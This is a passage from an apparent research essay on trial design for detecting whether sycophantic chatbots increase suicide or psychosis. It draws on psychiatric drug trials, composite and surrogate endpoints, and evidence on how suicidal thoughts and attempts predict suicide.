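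Katz, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Lithium Treatment in the Prevention of Repeat Suicide-Related Outcomes in Veterans*, added lithium or placebo to the usual care of 519 US veterans with depression or bipolar disorder who had survived a recent suicidal crisis. The composite endpoint combined suicide attempts, interrupted attempts, admissions to prevent an attempt, and suicides. Sixty-five veterans on lithium and 62 on placebo had such an event, a hazard ratio of 1.10 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.55). The trial stopped early for futility, meaning it was unlikely to show a benefit if it continued.

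The interval makes a reduction of more than about 23% in these events unlikely, at least for lithium as the veterans actually took it. But only 88 participants took more than 80% of their study medication, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Addition of lithium not associated with reduction in suicide incidence in veterans*. If lithium halved the event rate in those participants, who were 17% of the total, and did nothing for the others, the overall ratio would be about 0.92, and a trial would need around 4,000 events to detect it. A chatbot trial would have the same problem if many users rarely opened the variant they were assigned.

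The trial provides even less evidence about deaths, with one on lithium and three on placebo. Lithium could in principle make a smaller share of attempts fatal without reducing the number of attempts, and a composite outcome made up mostly of attempts and admissions would not detect that benefit. Similarly, a chatbot that discouraged people from confiding in anyone might make a larger share of attempts fatal without increasing their number.

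### Varenicline and the EAGLES trial

Varenicline helps people stop smoking. After reports of suicidal behaviour and other psychiatric symptoms among people taking it, the FDA gave it a boxed warning too. The EAGLES trial tested whether the drug caused these symptoms. As The Hospitalist reports, 8,144 smokers took part, about half of them with a psychiatric disorder. The trial randomly assigned them to varenicline, bupropion (an antidepressant that also helps smokers quit), a nicotine patch or placebo.

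At the ordinary US suicide rate, about 0.5 suicides would be expected among the trial's 8,144 participants over 24 weeks. The trial's endpoint therefore combined moderate and severe psychiatric side effects, from agitation to psychosis and suicide. These occurred in 4.0% of participants on varenicline, 4.5% on bupropion, 3.9% on the nicotine patch and 3.7% on placebo. The only suicide was in the placebo group.

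The average may have hidden a difference between the two halves of the trial. Among smokers without a psychiatric disorder, 1.3% had an event on varenicline and 2.4% on placebo. Among those with a disorder, 6.5% had an event on varenicline and 4.9% on placebo. The second difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval included an increase of up to about 3.6 percentage points. The trial was therefore less reassuring for smokers with a psychiatric disorder, the group doctors worried about most, than for those without one.

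The Carlat Report's *Varenicline and Bupropion Soaring Again With EAGLES* notes that the EAGLES trial was criticized for using an unvalidated scale for side effects. The FDA also found inconsistencies in how the researchers had collected the data, but the conclusions held when it excluded the unreliable data. The agency removed varenicline's boxed warning. Individual reports had justified a trial, and the trial did not confirm the large general risk they had seemed to suggest, though it could not exclude a small increase in suicide.

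### How a common event can dominate a composite

In all four cases, almost everything the researchers counted was something other than suicide:

| Study | Events counted | People with an event | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA analysis | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour | 87 of about 4,600 | 0 |
| InterSePT | Attempts, admissions or much worse suicidality | 24% v 32% in two years, for attempts and admissions | 8 of 980 |
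| Veterans Affairs | Attempts, interrupted attempts, admissions or suicide | 127 of 519 | 4 of 519 |
| EAGLES | Moderate and severe psychiatric side effects | About 4% of 8,144 | 1 of 8,144 |

A composite outcome mostly reflects its most common component, which is often the least severe. In InterSePT, adding suicides to hospital admissions gives 87 events on clozapine and 110 on olanzapine. Clozapine therefore appears to reduce "suicide or hospital admission" by about a fifth, although more patients died by suicide on clozapine than on olanzapine.

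Counting more events does not always increase a study's power. Suppose that sycophancy doubles the rate of suicide attempts, from 900 to 1,800 per 100,000 users a year, but does not affect suicidal thoughts, which 5,300 per 100,000 users have each year. Researchers who count only attempts need 66 events and about 4,900 person-years. If they also count thoughts, and for simplicity treat the two as separate events, the combined rate rises from 6,200 to 7,100, a ratio of only 1.15. They then need about 1,700 events and 26,000 person-years, which makes the study about five times as large.

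A 17% rise in suicidal thoughts with no change in attempts would produce the same ratio of 1.15. Researchers who reported only the composite could not tell whether a chatbot doubled suicide attempts or made more people think about suicide without acting on it.

Most composite analyses also count only each person's first event. If a patient enters hospital in March and dies by suicide in October, the analysis counts the admission but not the death. Researchers should therefore report every component separately, including later events, even when a component has too few events to give a statistically significant result.

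A composite outcome works best when its components are similarly severe and the exposure is likely to affect them in the same direction. For chatbots, suicide and medically serious attempts would be reasonable to combine. Adding psychotic episodes would be riskier, because a chatbot's agreement with false beliefs might cause psychosis without affecting suicide. Adding suicidal thoughts would require evidence that a chatbot's effect on them predicts its effect on suicide.

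### What carries over to chatbots

Of the drug-trial methods, the safeguards against biased counting apply best to chatbot studies. Reviewers should classify possible suicide attempts and psychotic episodes without knowing which chatbot a person used, and should use medical records because chat logs could reveal the chatbot. Medical records also reduce the problem Posner raised, since a sycophantic chatbot may encourage users to disclose suicidal thoughts that users of another chatbot keep to themselves.

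Chatbot trials could be easier to blind than some drug trials. Anand calls clozapine "nightmarish to blind" because it requires frequent blood tests and has recognisable side effects. A company can assign chatbot variants without telling users which one they have, although some may notice the difference in tone.

Psychiatric News (2014) describes an analysis in which people aged 24 and under who started antidepressants at high doses were twice as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those who started at typical doses. There was one additional case of self-harm for every 150 patients on a high dose, and no such pattern at ages 25 to 64. When risk rises with dose, a causal explanation becomes more plausible, and doctors can prescribe less. Dose is much harder to define for a chatbot because, unlike people who take the same tablet, people who use the same chatbot may receive very different amounts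 of sycophancy.

A drug's formula stays the same, so the results of EAGLES still apply to varenicline. But a company may withdraw a chatbot version before a trial of it finishes, and even a small update could change the risk.

Researchers could study sycophancy across many updates, much as the FDA combined trials of different antidepressants. If a company randomly gave 750,000 users a more sycophantic variant and another 750,000 a less sycophantic one for three months at each of three updates, the three comparisons would together provide about 1.1 million person-years. That would be enough to detect a ratio of 1.5 for suicide if the effect began at once and was similar each time. The statistician Joel Greenhouse was surprised by how little the FDA's results varied between classes of antidepressant. Nobody knows whether the effects of sycophancy would be as consistent across chatbots. Companies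 would also have to agree on definitions beforehand.

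## When an intermediate outcome can replace suicide or psychosis

A study could detect a 50% increase in serious suicidal thoughts by following about 2,900 users for a year, compared with 1.1 million for the same increase in suicides. But researchers can count suicidal thoughts in place of suicides only if a chatbot's effect on the thoughts predicts its effect on suicide. An intermediate outcome that passes this test is called a surrogate endpoint, and blood pressure is the usual example. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that trials of new blood pressure drugs need only show that the drugs lower blood pressure, because earlier trials showed that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes.

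### Why predicting an outcome is not enough

People who have suicidal thoughts are more likely than others to die by suicide. This association helps identify people at risk, but we can't infer from it how the suicide rate changes when a chatbot makes such thoughts more or less common.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with breast cancer. Some patients who receive drugs before surgery have no cancer left by the time of the operation. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, these patients had less than half the rate of later events, such as relapse or death, of patients who still had cancer (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet treatments that cleared the cancer in more patients did not reliably prevent more of these events. The treatments' effects on clearing the cancer explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on later events.

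Survival without relapse was a much better substitute for overall survival. In eight trials of drugs given after surgery for one type of breast cancer, the effect on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why a good predictor of an outcome can be a bad surrogate for it, and all of them could apply to chatbots. A treatment may affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might discourage people from seeking help without changing how often they think about suicide. The surrogate and the outcome may also share a cause. If losing a job leads to both suicidal thoughts and suicide, a chatbot that distracts people from the thoughts may leave their risk of suicide unchanged.

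Finally, people may respond to the surrogate. Doctors may treat patients more aggressively if their cancer has not cleared, which can erase the difference in outcomes between two earlier treatments. Similarly, a chatbot that causes more suicidal thoughts may also refer more users to crisis services, so the suicide rate could stay the same even if suicidal thoughts do cause suicide.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

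The standard warning about surrogate outcomes comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors hoped that suppressing those beats would save lives. In 1985, the FDA approved flecainide, a drug that suppresses them, for a more serious rhythm disorder. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppression prevented sudden death.

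The trial randomly assigned drugs or placebos only to patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate had already improved. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The risk of death was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs.

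Non-fatal events, such as fainting and further heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so a composite endpoint made up mostly of them would have hidden the extra deaths.

The researchers discovered the harm because deaths were common. Patients on placebo died at a rate of about 4,200 per 100,000 a year, or 300 times the US suicide rate. In a trial of the same length with 1,498 ordinary chatbot users, we would expect about 0.2 suicides. A chatbot that improved a surrogate while more than doubling the suicide rate would almost certainly pass such a trial.

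A treatment can also help patients without changing the surrogate. Ellenberg describes a trial of interferon gamma in patients with a rare immune disease. The drug prevented serious infections but did not change the laboratory markers through which researchers thought it worked. Similarly, a chatbot could affect suicide or psychosis even if the intermediate outcome does not change.

### Prentice's criteria

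In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a surrogate. A measure is a surrogate if a test of whether a treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually turn this definition into four criteria. Here $Z$ is the chatbot a person used, $S$ is the intermediate outcome and $T$ is the severe outcome.

| Criterion | In symbols | For sycophancy, suicidal thoughts and suicide |
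|---|---|---|
| The exposure affects the severe outcome | $P(T \mid Z) \neq P(T)$ | The suicide rate differs between chatbots |
| The exposure affects the intermediate outcome | $P(S \mid Z) \neq P(S)$ | Suicidal thoughts are more common with one chatbot |
| The two outcomes are associated | $P(T \mid S) \neq P(T)$ | People with suicidal thoughts have a higher suicide rate |
| The intermediate outcome captures the whole effect | $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$ | Among people with the same thoughts, the suicide rate is the same with either chatbot |

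The fourth criterion matters most. In an invented example, people with suicidal thoughts have a suicide rate of 200 per 100,000 a year and everyone else has a rate of 3.6, whichever chatbot they use. If 5.3% of users have such thoughts, the overall rate is 14. If a sycophantic chatbot doubles that share to 10.6%, the overall rate rises to 24.4, a ratio of 1.74. In this example, researchers could calculate the effect on suicide from the effect on suicidal thoughts alone.

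Real measures rarely come close to meeting this requirement, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It is also hard to test, because researchers have to show that no difference in suicide remains between the chatbots after accounting for suicidal thoughts. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* lists lack of statistical power as a main difficulty. With ten suicides, researchers would probably find no significant difference, so almost any measure associated with suicide would seem to meet the fourth criterion.

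Random assignment does not fully protect this comparison from bias, because people develop suicidal thoughts after they start using the chatbot. If a sycophantic chatbot causes mild suicidal thoughts in people who were previously well, the users with such thoughts in that group will be less ill on average than those in the other group. Their suicide rate could then be lower than the other group's even if the chatbot had made each of them more likely to die.

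Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe an alternative that avoids this problem. It considers only people whose intermediate outcome would be the same with either treatment. If the treatments still affect the severe outcome differently among these people, the intermediate outcome doesn't capture the treatments' full effect. But nobody can observe how the same person would have felt with the other chatbot, so researchers need further assumptions to identify these people.

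### The proportion of the effect explained

A less demanding approach is to estimate how much of the effect passes through the intermediate outcome. Researchers calculate the logarithm of the rate ratio twice, first without adjusting for the intermediate outcome ($\beta$) and then with the adjustment ($\beta_S$). The proportion explained is:

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If sycophancy raises the suicide rate by 50% overall, but by 20% among users with the same level of suicidal thoughts, the proportion of the effect explained by suicidal thoughts is $1 - \ln 1.2/\ln 1.5$, or 55%.

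The estimated proportion of an effect that passes through a surrogate is very imprecise unless the effect on the severe outcome is large and well measured. With 191 suicides, an observed ratio of 1.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.13 to 1.99. Even if researchers knew the exact size of the effect that passes through suicidal thoughts, the proportion could be anywhere from 32% to 183%. The measure is not a true proportion, so it can exceed 100%, and it is negative when the effect through the surrogate and the total effect are in opposite directions.

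The proportion has the same problem with shared causes as Prentice's fourth criterion. If job loss causes both suicidal thoughts and suicide, adjusting for the thoughts partly adjusts for job loss. Buyse and colleagues note that methods for separating causes from associations rely on untestable assumptions.

### Validation across many trials

Researchers can avoid asking how a surrogate works by checking whether it has predicted treatment effects in the past. They collect many randomised trials that measured both outcomes, and plot each trial's effect on the severe outcome against its effect on the intermediate one. If $\alpha_i$ is the true effect on the intermediate outcome in trial $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the true effect on the severe outcome, both as logarithms of a ratio, a simple model is:

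$$\beta_i = a + b\,\alpha_i + e_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(e_i)}{\text{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

The line, with intercept $a$ and slope $b$, gives the predicted effect, and $e_i$ is the prediction error. $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is the share of the variation in effects on the severe outcome that the line explains.

Suppose that past trials gave an intercept of 0, a slope of 0.6 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. A new chatbot that raised suicidal thoughts by 50% would then have a predicted ratio for suicide of 1.28, with a 95% range of 1.05 to 1.55. The surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on suicidal thoughts that would reliably predict an increase in suicide, is a ratio of about 1.39. In practice it would be higher, because the estimates of the line and of the new chatbot's effect would also have errors.

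A prediction can have the wrong sign even when the correlation across trials is strong. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, point out that the risk of the two effects going in opposite directions also depends on their size. If a chatbot raised suicidal thoughts by only 10%, the same line would leave a 28% chance that it lowered the suicide rate. This matters for sycophancy, because a small average effect is more plausible than a large one.

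Many commonly used surrogates do badly on this test. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of cancer trials in which 52% of surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with the effect on survival, and only 23% had one of at least 0.85.

A surrogate can also become less predictive over time. In ten older trials in advanced bowel cancer, treatment effects on progression-free survival and overall survival had an $R^2$ of 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials found an $R^2$ of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest the link weakened because more treatments had become available to patients whose cancer progressed, and these could prolong their lives whichever drug they had first. Similarly, a company could weaken the link between suicidal thoughts and suicide by improving how its chatbot responds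 to users in crisis.

### The surrogate paradox

The most dangerous failure is what *Criteria for surrogate end points* named the "surrogate paradox". A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps the patient, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two million people use a less sycophantic chatbot for a year, and two million similar people use a more sycophantic one. The more sycophantic chatbot reassures its users, so the share who report high distress falls from 20% to 15%. But it also replaces human help, so the share of highly distressed users who confide in a friend, relative or professional falls from 60% to 20%.

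| Users | Suicide rate per 100,000 | Less sycophantic: users | Suicides | More sycophantic: users | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly distressed, with human help | 20 | 240,000 | 48 | 60,000 | 12 |
| Highly distressed, without human help | 95 | 160,000 | 152 | 240,000 | 228 |
| Not highly distressed | 5 | 1,600,000 | 80 | 1,700,000 | 85 |
| Total | | 2,000,000 | 280 | 2,000,000 | 325 |

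Highly distressed users have a much higher suicide rate with either chatbot, so distress is a good predictor of suicide. The sycophantic chatbot reduces distress by a quarter but raises the suicide rate by 16%. Researchers who assumed that it affects suicide only by reducing distress would expect 235 suicides among its users, compared with 280 among the other chatbot's users, but there are actually 325.

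A trial with about 900 people per group would have 80% power to detect the fall in distress. Even with two million people per group, it would have only about 45% power to detect the increase in suicides. A company could therefore easily find strong evidence that the chatbot reduced distress without finding statistically significant evidence that it increased suicides.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For distress and suicide, they are:

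- More distressed users have a suicide rate at least as high as less distressed users.
- The new chatbot does not increase distress at any level of severity.
- Among equally distressed users, the new chatbot does not raise the suicide rate. In symbols, $P(T=1 \mid S=s, Z=1) \le P(T=1 \mid S=s, Z=0)$ for every level of distress $s$.

The example meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the suicide rate among highly distressed users rises from 50 to 80 per 100,000. Researchers can check the first two conditions with ordinary data on distress and suicide, but to check the third they need to compare suicide rates between the two chatbots.

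A chatbot that displaces human help can affect suicide risk without changing distress. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe other ways the surrogate paradox can arise. One is an unmeasured shared cause of the surrogate and the true outcome. Another is a treatment that improves the surrogate in some people and affects the true outcome in others. For example, a chatbot might reassure many mildly worried users who were never likely to die by suicide, while isolating a few who were. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate causes the outcome.

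### Combining several intermediate outcomes

In the hypothetical example, researchers would have predicted the harm if they had measured help from other people as well as distress. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposes combining several intermediate outcomes into one prediction of the final outcome. For psychosis, such an index might include delusional conviction, sleep and contact with friends.

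The method uses two groups of people. In the first, researchers have observed the intermediate outcomes and the severe outcome, but not which chatbot people used. Health records might provide these data. In the second, a randomised experiment, they know each person's chatbot and intermediate outcomes but not the severe outcome. They use the first group to estimate the risk of the severe outcome for each combination of intermediate outcomes $s$ and earlier characteristics $x$, such as age and sex:

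$$\mu(s, x) = E[T \mid S = s, X = x]$$

They then calculate this risk for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the average risks in the two chatbot groups is the estimated effect on the severe outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They treated the programme's Riverside site as the experiment and used data from three other sites to make the predictions. From employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first six quarters, they could estimate the effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the final results. This is encouraging, but early employment resembles later employment much more closely than distress resembles suicide.

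The method needs three assumptions. The first is that assignment in the experiment was random, or that researchers can adjust for any differences. A company can ensure this. The second is that the intermediate outcomes together meet Prentice's fourth criterion. Adding more measures makes this assumption more plausible, but researchers can only include effects they have thought of. An index of distress, sleep and hopelessness would still have missed the loss of human help.

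The third assumption is that the intermediate outcomes predict the severe outcome equally well in both groups. This could easily fail with health records, because people seek treatment when they are ill. If an index built from such records linked treatment to higher risk, a chatbot that kept people away from doctors could appear to lower their risk. Researchers would need to adjust for how ill people were before they sought help.

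A surrogate index can have a narrow confidence interval because intermediate outcomes are common, but the interval doesn't account for the possibility that these assumptions are wrong. Athey and colleagues derive limits on the resulting bias and recommend building a library of indices that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several studies. No index seems to have such a record for the effects of chatbots on suicide or psychosis.

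### Why validation needs the missing studies

Trial-level validation requires studies that measured a chatbot's effect on both the intermediate outcome and the severe one. But researchers want to use an intermediate outcome because existing studies are too small to measure effects on the severe outcome.

Suppose researchers have 20 randomised comparisons of chatbots, and the true rate ratios for suicide mostly lie between 0.75 and 1.34. Suppose also that effects on suicidal thoughts predict these ratios perfectly, so the true $R^2$ is 1. Random variation in the number of suicides would still make the measured $R^2$ much lower.

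| Suicides per comparison | Person-years for all 20 comparisons | Typical measured $R^2$ for a perfect surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 6.3 million | 0.20 |
| 191 | 27 million | 0.52 |
| 945 | 135 million | 0.84 |

With 44 suicides in each comparison, chance error would make even a perfect surrogate look nearly useless. Statistical models can correct for this error, but the corrected estimate would be very uncertain. The later bowel cancer analysis included 16,762 patients with a disease that kills many of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its $R^2$ still ran from 0.24 to 0.68.

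A single comparison with 945 suicides would have 80% power to detect a ratio of 1.2 directly. By the time researchers had enough data to validate a surrogate for sycophancy, they would know much of what they had wanted to learn from it. Validating it could still be useful, because they could then test later chatbots within weeks. They would have to keep checking the surrogate as models, safeguards and users changed.

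A surrogate index avoids the need for studies that link chatbots to deaths by assuming that the chatbot affects the severe outcome only through the measures in the index. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could test this assumption if they had observed the treatment, the surrogates and the final outcome in the same people.

### What researchers can borrow from other treatments

Researchers could instead estimate the relationship between intermediate and severe outcomes from trials of drugs, psychotherapy or crisis support. This assumes that the relationship is the same for chatbots. If a drug and a chatbot both reduced suicidal thoughts by 20%, the chatbot would have to reduce suicide by as much as the drug did.

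An intermediate outcome that works for one treatment may not work for another. Manyara and colleagues note that even for blood pressure, the size of the benefit differed between classes of drug in an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants. They say that researchers would need more evidence before relying on blood pressure to judge a surgical treatment. Sycophancy differs from a psychiatric drug far more than one blood pressure drug differs from another. Researchers studying sycophancy also need to predict harm, and a relationship found in trials of treatments that reduce suicidal thoughts may not hold for a product that increases them.

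There is also little to borrow. The FDA's antidepressant analysis and the InterSePT and Veterans Affairs trials recorded only 12 suicides between them. Studies that follow people over time have many more deaths, but they usually show only that an intermediate outcome predicts suicide in individuals. (How well particular measures do so, such as suicide attempts or delusional conviction, is a separate question.)

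Researchers who borrow a relationship should therefore widen the range of predictions to allow for the difference in context. If the standard deviation of the prediction errors in the earlier example were 0.25 instead of 0.10, the range for the suicide ratio would be 0.78 to 2.08 instead of 1.05 to 1.55, and there would be about a one-in-six chance that the chatbot reduced suicide. Nobody knows how much wider the range should be for chatbots, so researchers should report results for several values of the standard deviation.

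Some intermediate outcomes also matter in themselves. Suicidal thoughts are distressing, so a company that finds its chatbot causes more of them has a reason to change it, even if they are not a valid surrogate for suicide. If a study finds fewer suicidal thoughts, the company can claim that benefit but should not claim to have prevented suicides.

### What a trial protocol should disclose

SPIRIT-Surrogate is a checklist for the protocols of randomised trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues developed it through a consensus meeting and a survey of 195 people, including researchers, regulators and patients. It covers any measure used as a surrogate, validated or not. The table applies the checklist's nine items to a one-year trial of 2,900 chatbot users.

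| What the protocol should state | Possible entry for a chatbot trial |
|---|---|
| That the main outcome is a surrogate, and what it replaces | Suicidal thoughts, in place of suicide |
| Why the trial uses a surrogate | A trial of suicide would need about 1.1 million person-years |
| Which other surrogates the researchers considered | Suicide attempts, which would need about 17,000 person-years |
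| Evidence that the surrogate is valid, including in this context | No trial-level evidence for chatbots |
| Whether the sample size is based on an effect large enough to predict a benefit on the target outcome | No, because no surrogate threshold effect is known |
| Plans to verify the result on the target outcome | Linkage to death records, pooled with later trials |
| Whether the trial can capture potential harms | No, because only about 0.4 suicides are expected |
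| Whether and how participants will learn about the surrogate | The consent form says that the trial cannot show an effect on suicide |
| How other researchers can use the data, if the trial records both outcomes | Controlled access to anonymised data |

Researchers have often left out this information. Manyara and colleagues cite an audit of 109 trials that used a surrogate as the main outcome. Only 37 of them discussed whether the surrogate was valid. Manyara and colleagues also could not find a published protocol that showed how to tell participants about the surrogate. In a survey of cardiovascular trials, only 27% of those using surrogates led to a later trial of the outcome that mattered.

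They also recommend recording the target outcome even when a trial is too small to test it. In the BELLINI trial, the cancer drug venetoclax improved the main outcome, which was how long patients lived without their cancer progressing. But the researchers also recorded deaths, found more among patients taking the drug, and stopped the trial early.

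## Suicidal thoughts, self-harm and attempts as substitutes for suicide

The main candidates to replace suicide as an outcome are distress, suicidal thoughts, plans, self-harm and attempts. They predict suicide less well than most people expect, and hardly any trials have recorded enough deaths to show whether reducing one of them also prevents suicide.

### How strongly each measure predicts suicide

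*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies that followed people over time. No broad category of risk factor predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths much better than chance, and prediction had not improved in 50 years. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Chance would give 0.5. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) report 0.58 for single risk factors, and 0.60 to 0.80 for models that combine many factors to identify people who attempt suicide.

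*Self-injurious thoughts and behaviors as risk factors* (Ribeiro, Franklin and colleagues, 2016) looked more closely at earlier suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The table shows their odds ratios for later suicide. The frequencies are annual figures for US adults from SAMHSA's 2025 survey, except the one for self-harm, which comes from *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon and colleagues, 2016). That study searched the records of 509,945 American outpatients over up to seven years.

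| Measure | How common | Odds ratio for later suicide | Estimates pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 5.3% | 1.95 | 6 |
| Suicide plan | 1.8% | 1.44 | 7 |
| Self-harm, with or without intent to die | 1.2% of outpatients | 1.51 | 33 |
| Suicide attempt | 0.9% | 2.03 | 21 |

Suicide plans predicted suicide no better than suicidal thoughts did, even though planning seems closer to the act. With so few estimates, the difference between them could be chance. The table probably also understates how much the risk for people with these thoughts or behaviors differs from that of ordinary people, because three-quarters of the estimates for death came from samples in which everyone had already harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts. In those samples the average odds ratio for all such measures was 1.42, compared with 2.82 in the general population.

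General distress is even more common. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* (2016) followed 391,492 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration, 30% of whom had at least moderate symptoms of depression. The suicide rate per 100,000 person-years was 32 among patients with minimal symptoms, 87 with moderate symptoms and 88 with severe symptoms. If a chatbot moved users from moderate to severe symptoms, their average distress score would rise, but these rates would predict almost no increase in suicides.

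Hopelessness roughly doubles the odds of later suicide in long-term studies, about as much as suicidal thoughts do. Scores on depression questionnaires predict later suicidal thoughts and attempts, but not suicide deaths. Social problems, which a chatbot could worsen by replacing human company, predict suicide only weakly. *Effects of Depression-Associated Factors across Outcomes* gives an odds ratio of 1.32, barely distinguishable from no association.

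### Item 9 and the Columbia scale

The PHQ-9 is a nine-item depression questionnaire that many clinics use routinely. Item 9 asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has had thoughts of being "better off dead or of hurting yourself in some way". The possible answers are "not at all", "several days", "more than half the days" and "nearly every day". This one item therefore covers a passive wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide and thoughts of self-harm without any wish to die.

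The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale is more detailed. *Predicting six month follow‐up of suicidal thoughts and attempts among youth* describes an adapted version that rates how often suicidal thoughts occur, how long they last, how well the person can control them, what deters the person from acting and why they have the thoughts. It also includes separate questions on whether the person has attempted suicide and whether they have tried to harm themselves at least partly to end their life. The second question can identify attempts that the person would not call suicide attempts.

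Simon and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on item 9. They linked 1.2 million questionnaires to medical records and death certificates, and found 9,203 non-fatal attempts and 484 suicides. Over two years, the risk of an attempt was about 0.5% after an answer of "not at all" and 3.5% after "nearly every day". The risk of suicide was about 0.04% after the first answer and 0.19% after the second. People with frequent thoughts were therefore about seven times as likely to attempt suicide, but only about five times as likely to die by it. The extra risk was greatest soon after the questionnaire but lasted at least 18 months.

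Severe depression could cause both the thoughts and the suicides. Veterans who answered "nearly every day" died by suicide at 3.7 times the rate of those who answered "not at all", and at 3.0 times the rate after adjustment for age, sex, diagnoses and other depressive symptoms. Most of the association remained, though adjustment cannot remove the influence of unrecorded causes. Psychiatric News (2019) reports that the item also strongly predicted suicide attempts within 90 days among people with psychotic disorders.

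### Why many people who die had denied suicidal thoughts

Of the 310 veterans who died by suicide, 222 (72%) had answered "not at all" to item 9 on their most recent questionnaire. In Simon and colleagues' study, 36% of the people who died within 30 days had given that answer. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 68% of adolescents who attempted suicide within a year had not reported any thoughts of death or self-harm on item 9.

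The size of the groups is part of the explanation. Veterans who answered "not at all" had about a quarter of the suicide rate of those who answered "nearly every day", but there were 40 times as many of them. Many may also have answered truthfully, since the item covers only two weeks and 130 of the 222 died more than six months after answering it. Their thoughts could have begun after they answered.

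Others probably concealed their thoughts. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* cites interviews in which veterans said they had denied suicidal thoughts because they were ashamed, thought the thoughts were too private to share with strangers, or feared the consequences of telling the truth. Concealment seems more likely when a person dies soon after answering, and 19 of the 31 veterans who died within 30 days had answered "not at all".

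The reason for the denials affects what a study of suicidal thoughts can predict. Suppose a chatbot increased the share of people who report such thoughts by half, from 12.4% (the veterans' figure) to 18.6%. Suppose also that the thoughts caused the whole difference in suicide rates between veterans who reported them and veterans who did not. If the chatbot affected suicide only through reported thoughts, the overall suicide rate would rise from 53.9 to 58.7 per 100,000, or 9%. Confirming an increase that small would require data on about 4,200 suicides.

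Suppose instead that everyone who died had suicidal thoughts by the time of death, and that the chatbot also increased hidden and later thoughts by 50%. If the new thoughts were as dangerous as the existing ones, suicides would rise by 50%. The questionnaire would give the same result in both cases.

The difference in disclosure that Posner suspected in the antidepressant trials could also distort answers to a questionnaire. If suicidal thoughts were equally common among users of a sycophantic chatbot and users of another, but 80% of those affected in the first group admitted to them and only 60% in the second, the thoughts would appear a third more common in the first group.

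### Whether treatments that reduce suicidal thoughts prevent suicide

In *Is Suicide Ideation a Surrogate Endpoint for Geriatric Suicide?*, Links, Heisel and Quastel reviewed research on whether treatment changes suicidal thoughts in older people and whether that change leads to fewer suicides. Of the 19 articles they included, six supported using suicidal thoughts as a surrogate for suicide, one did not and 12 gave too little information to tell. They call the evidence modest, partly because there were few randomised trials of treatments for suicidal older people.

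The treatments most similar to chatbots are apps, websites and text messages. Arshad, Gauntlett and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Review of the Evidence Supporting Mobile‐ and Internet‐Based Psychological Interventions*, found 22 trials of such treatments for people with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The treatments reduced suicidal thoughts compared with usual care, but the effect was no longer clear when the analysis also included trials that compared them with another active treatment. Too few randomised trials had data on self-harm or suicide attempts for a pooled analysis, so the review cannot show whether the reduction in suicidal thoughts led to a change in behaviour.

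Shi and colleagues found no significant effect on either suicidal thoughts or attempts in randomised trials of prevention programmes for men. We can learn little from this agreement between the two outcomes, because most of the trials were too small to detect a moderate effect on attempts.

In the drug trials described earlier, clozapine reduced attempts but showed no reduction in suicides, while lithium appeared to reduce suicide much more than self-harm. Neither drug's trials recorded enough deaths to show whether its effects on the two outcomes really differ.

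Larger studies seldom measure both suicide and the outcomes used as substitutes for it. Of the 72 studies in the meta-analysis *Suicide before and during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 25 measured both suicidal thoughts and attempts, one measured both attempts and deaths, and none measured both thoughts and deaths. Trials are usually too small to provide the missing evidence. Ashour (2026), in *Clinical Trial Evidence on Suicide Risk Assessment and Prevention Strategies*, reviewed eight completed trials. Five had fewer than 300 participants, and the largest had 18,882. Even if all 18,882 had suicidal thoughts nearly every day, only about 18 would be expected to die by suicide in a year, based on Simon and colleagues' figures.

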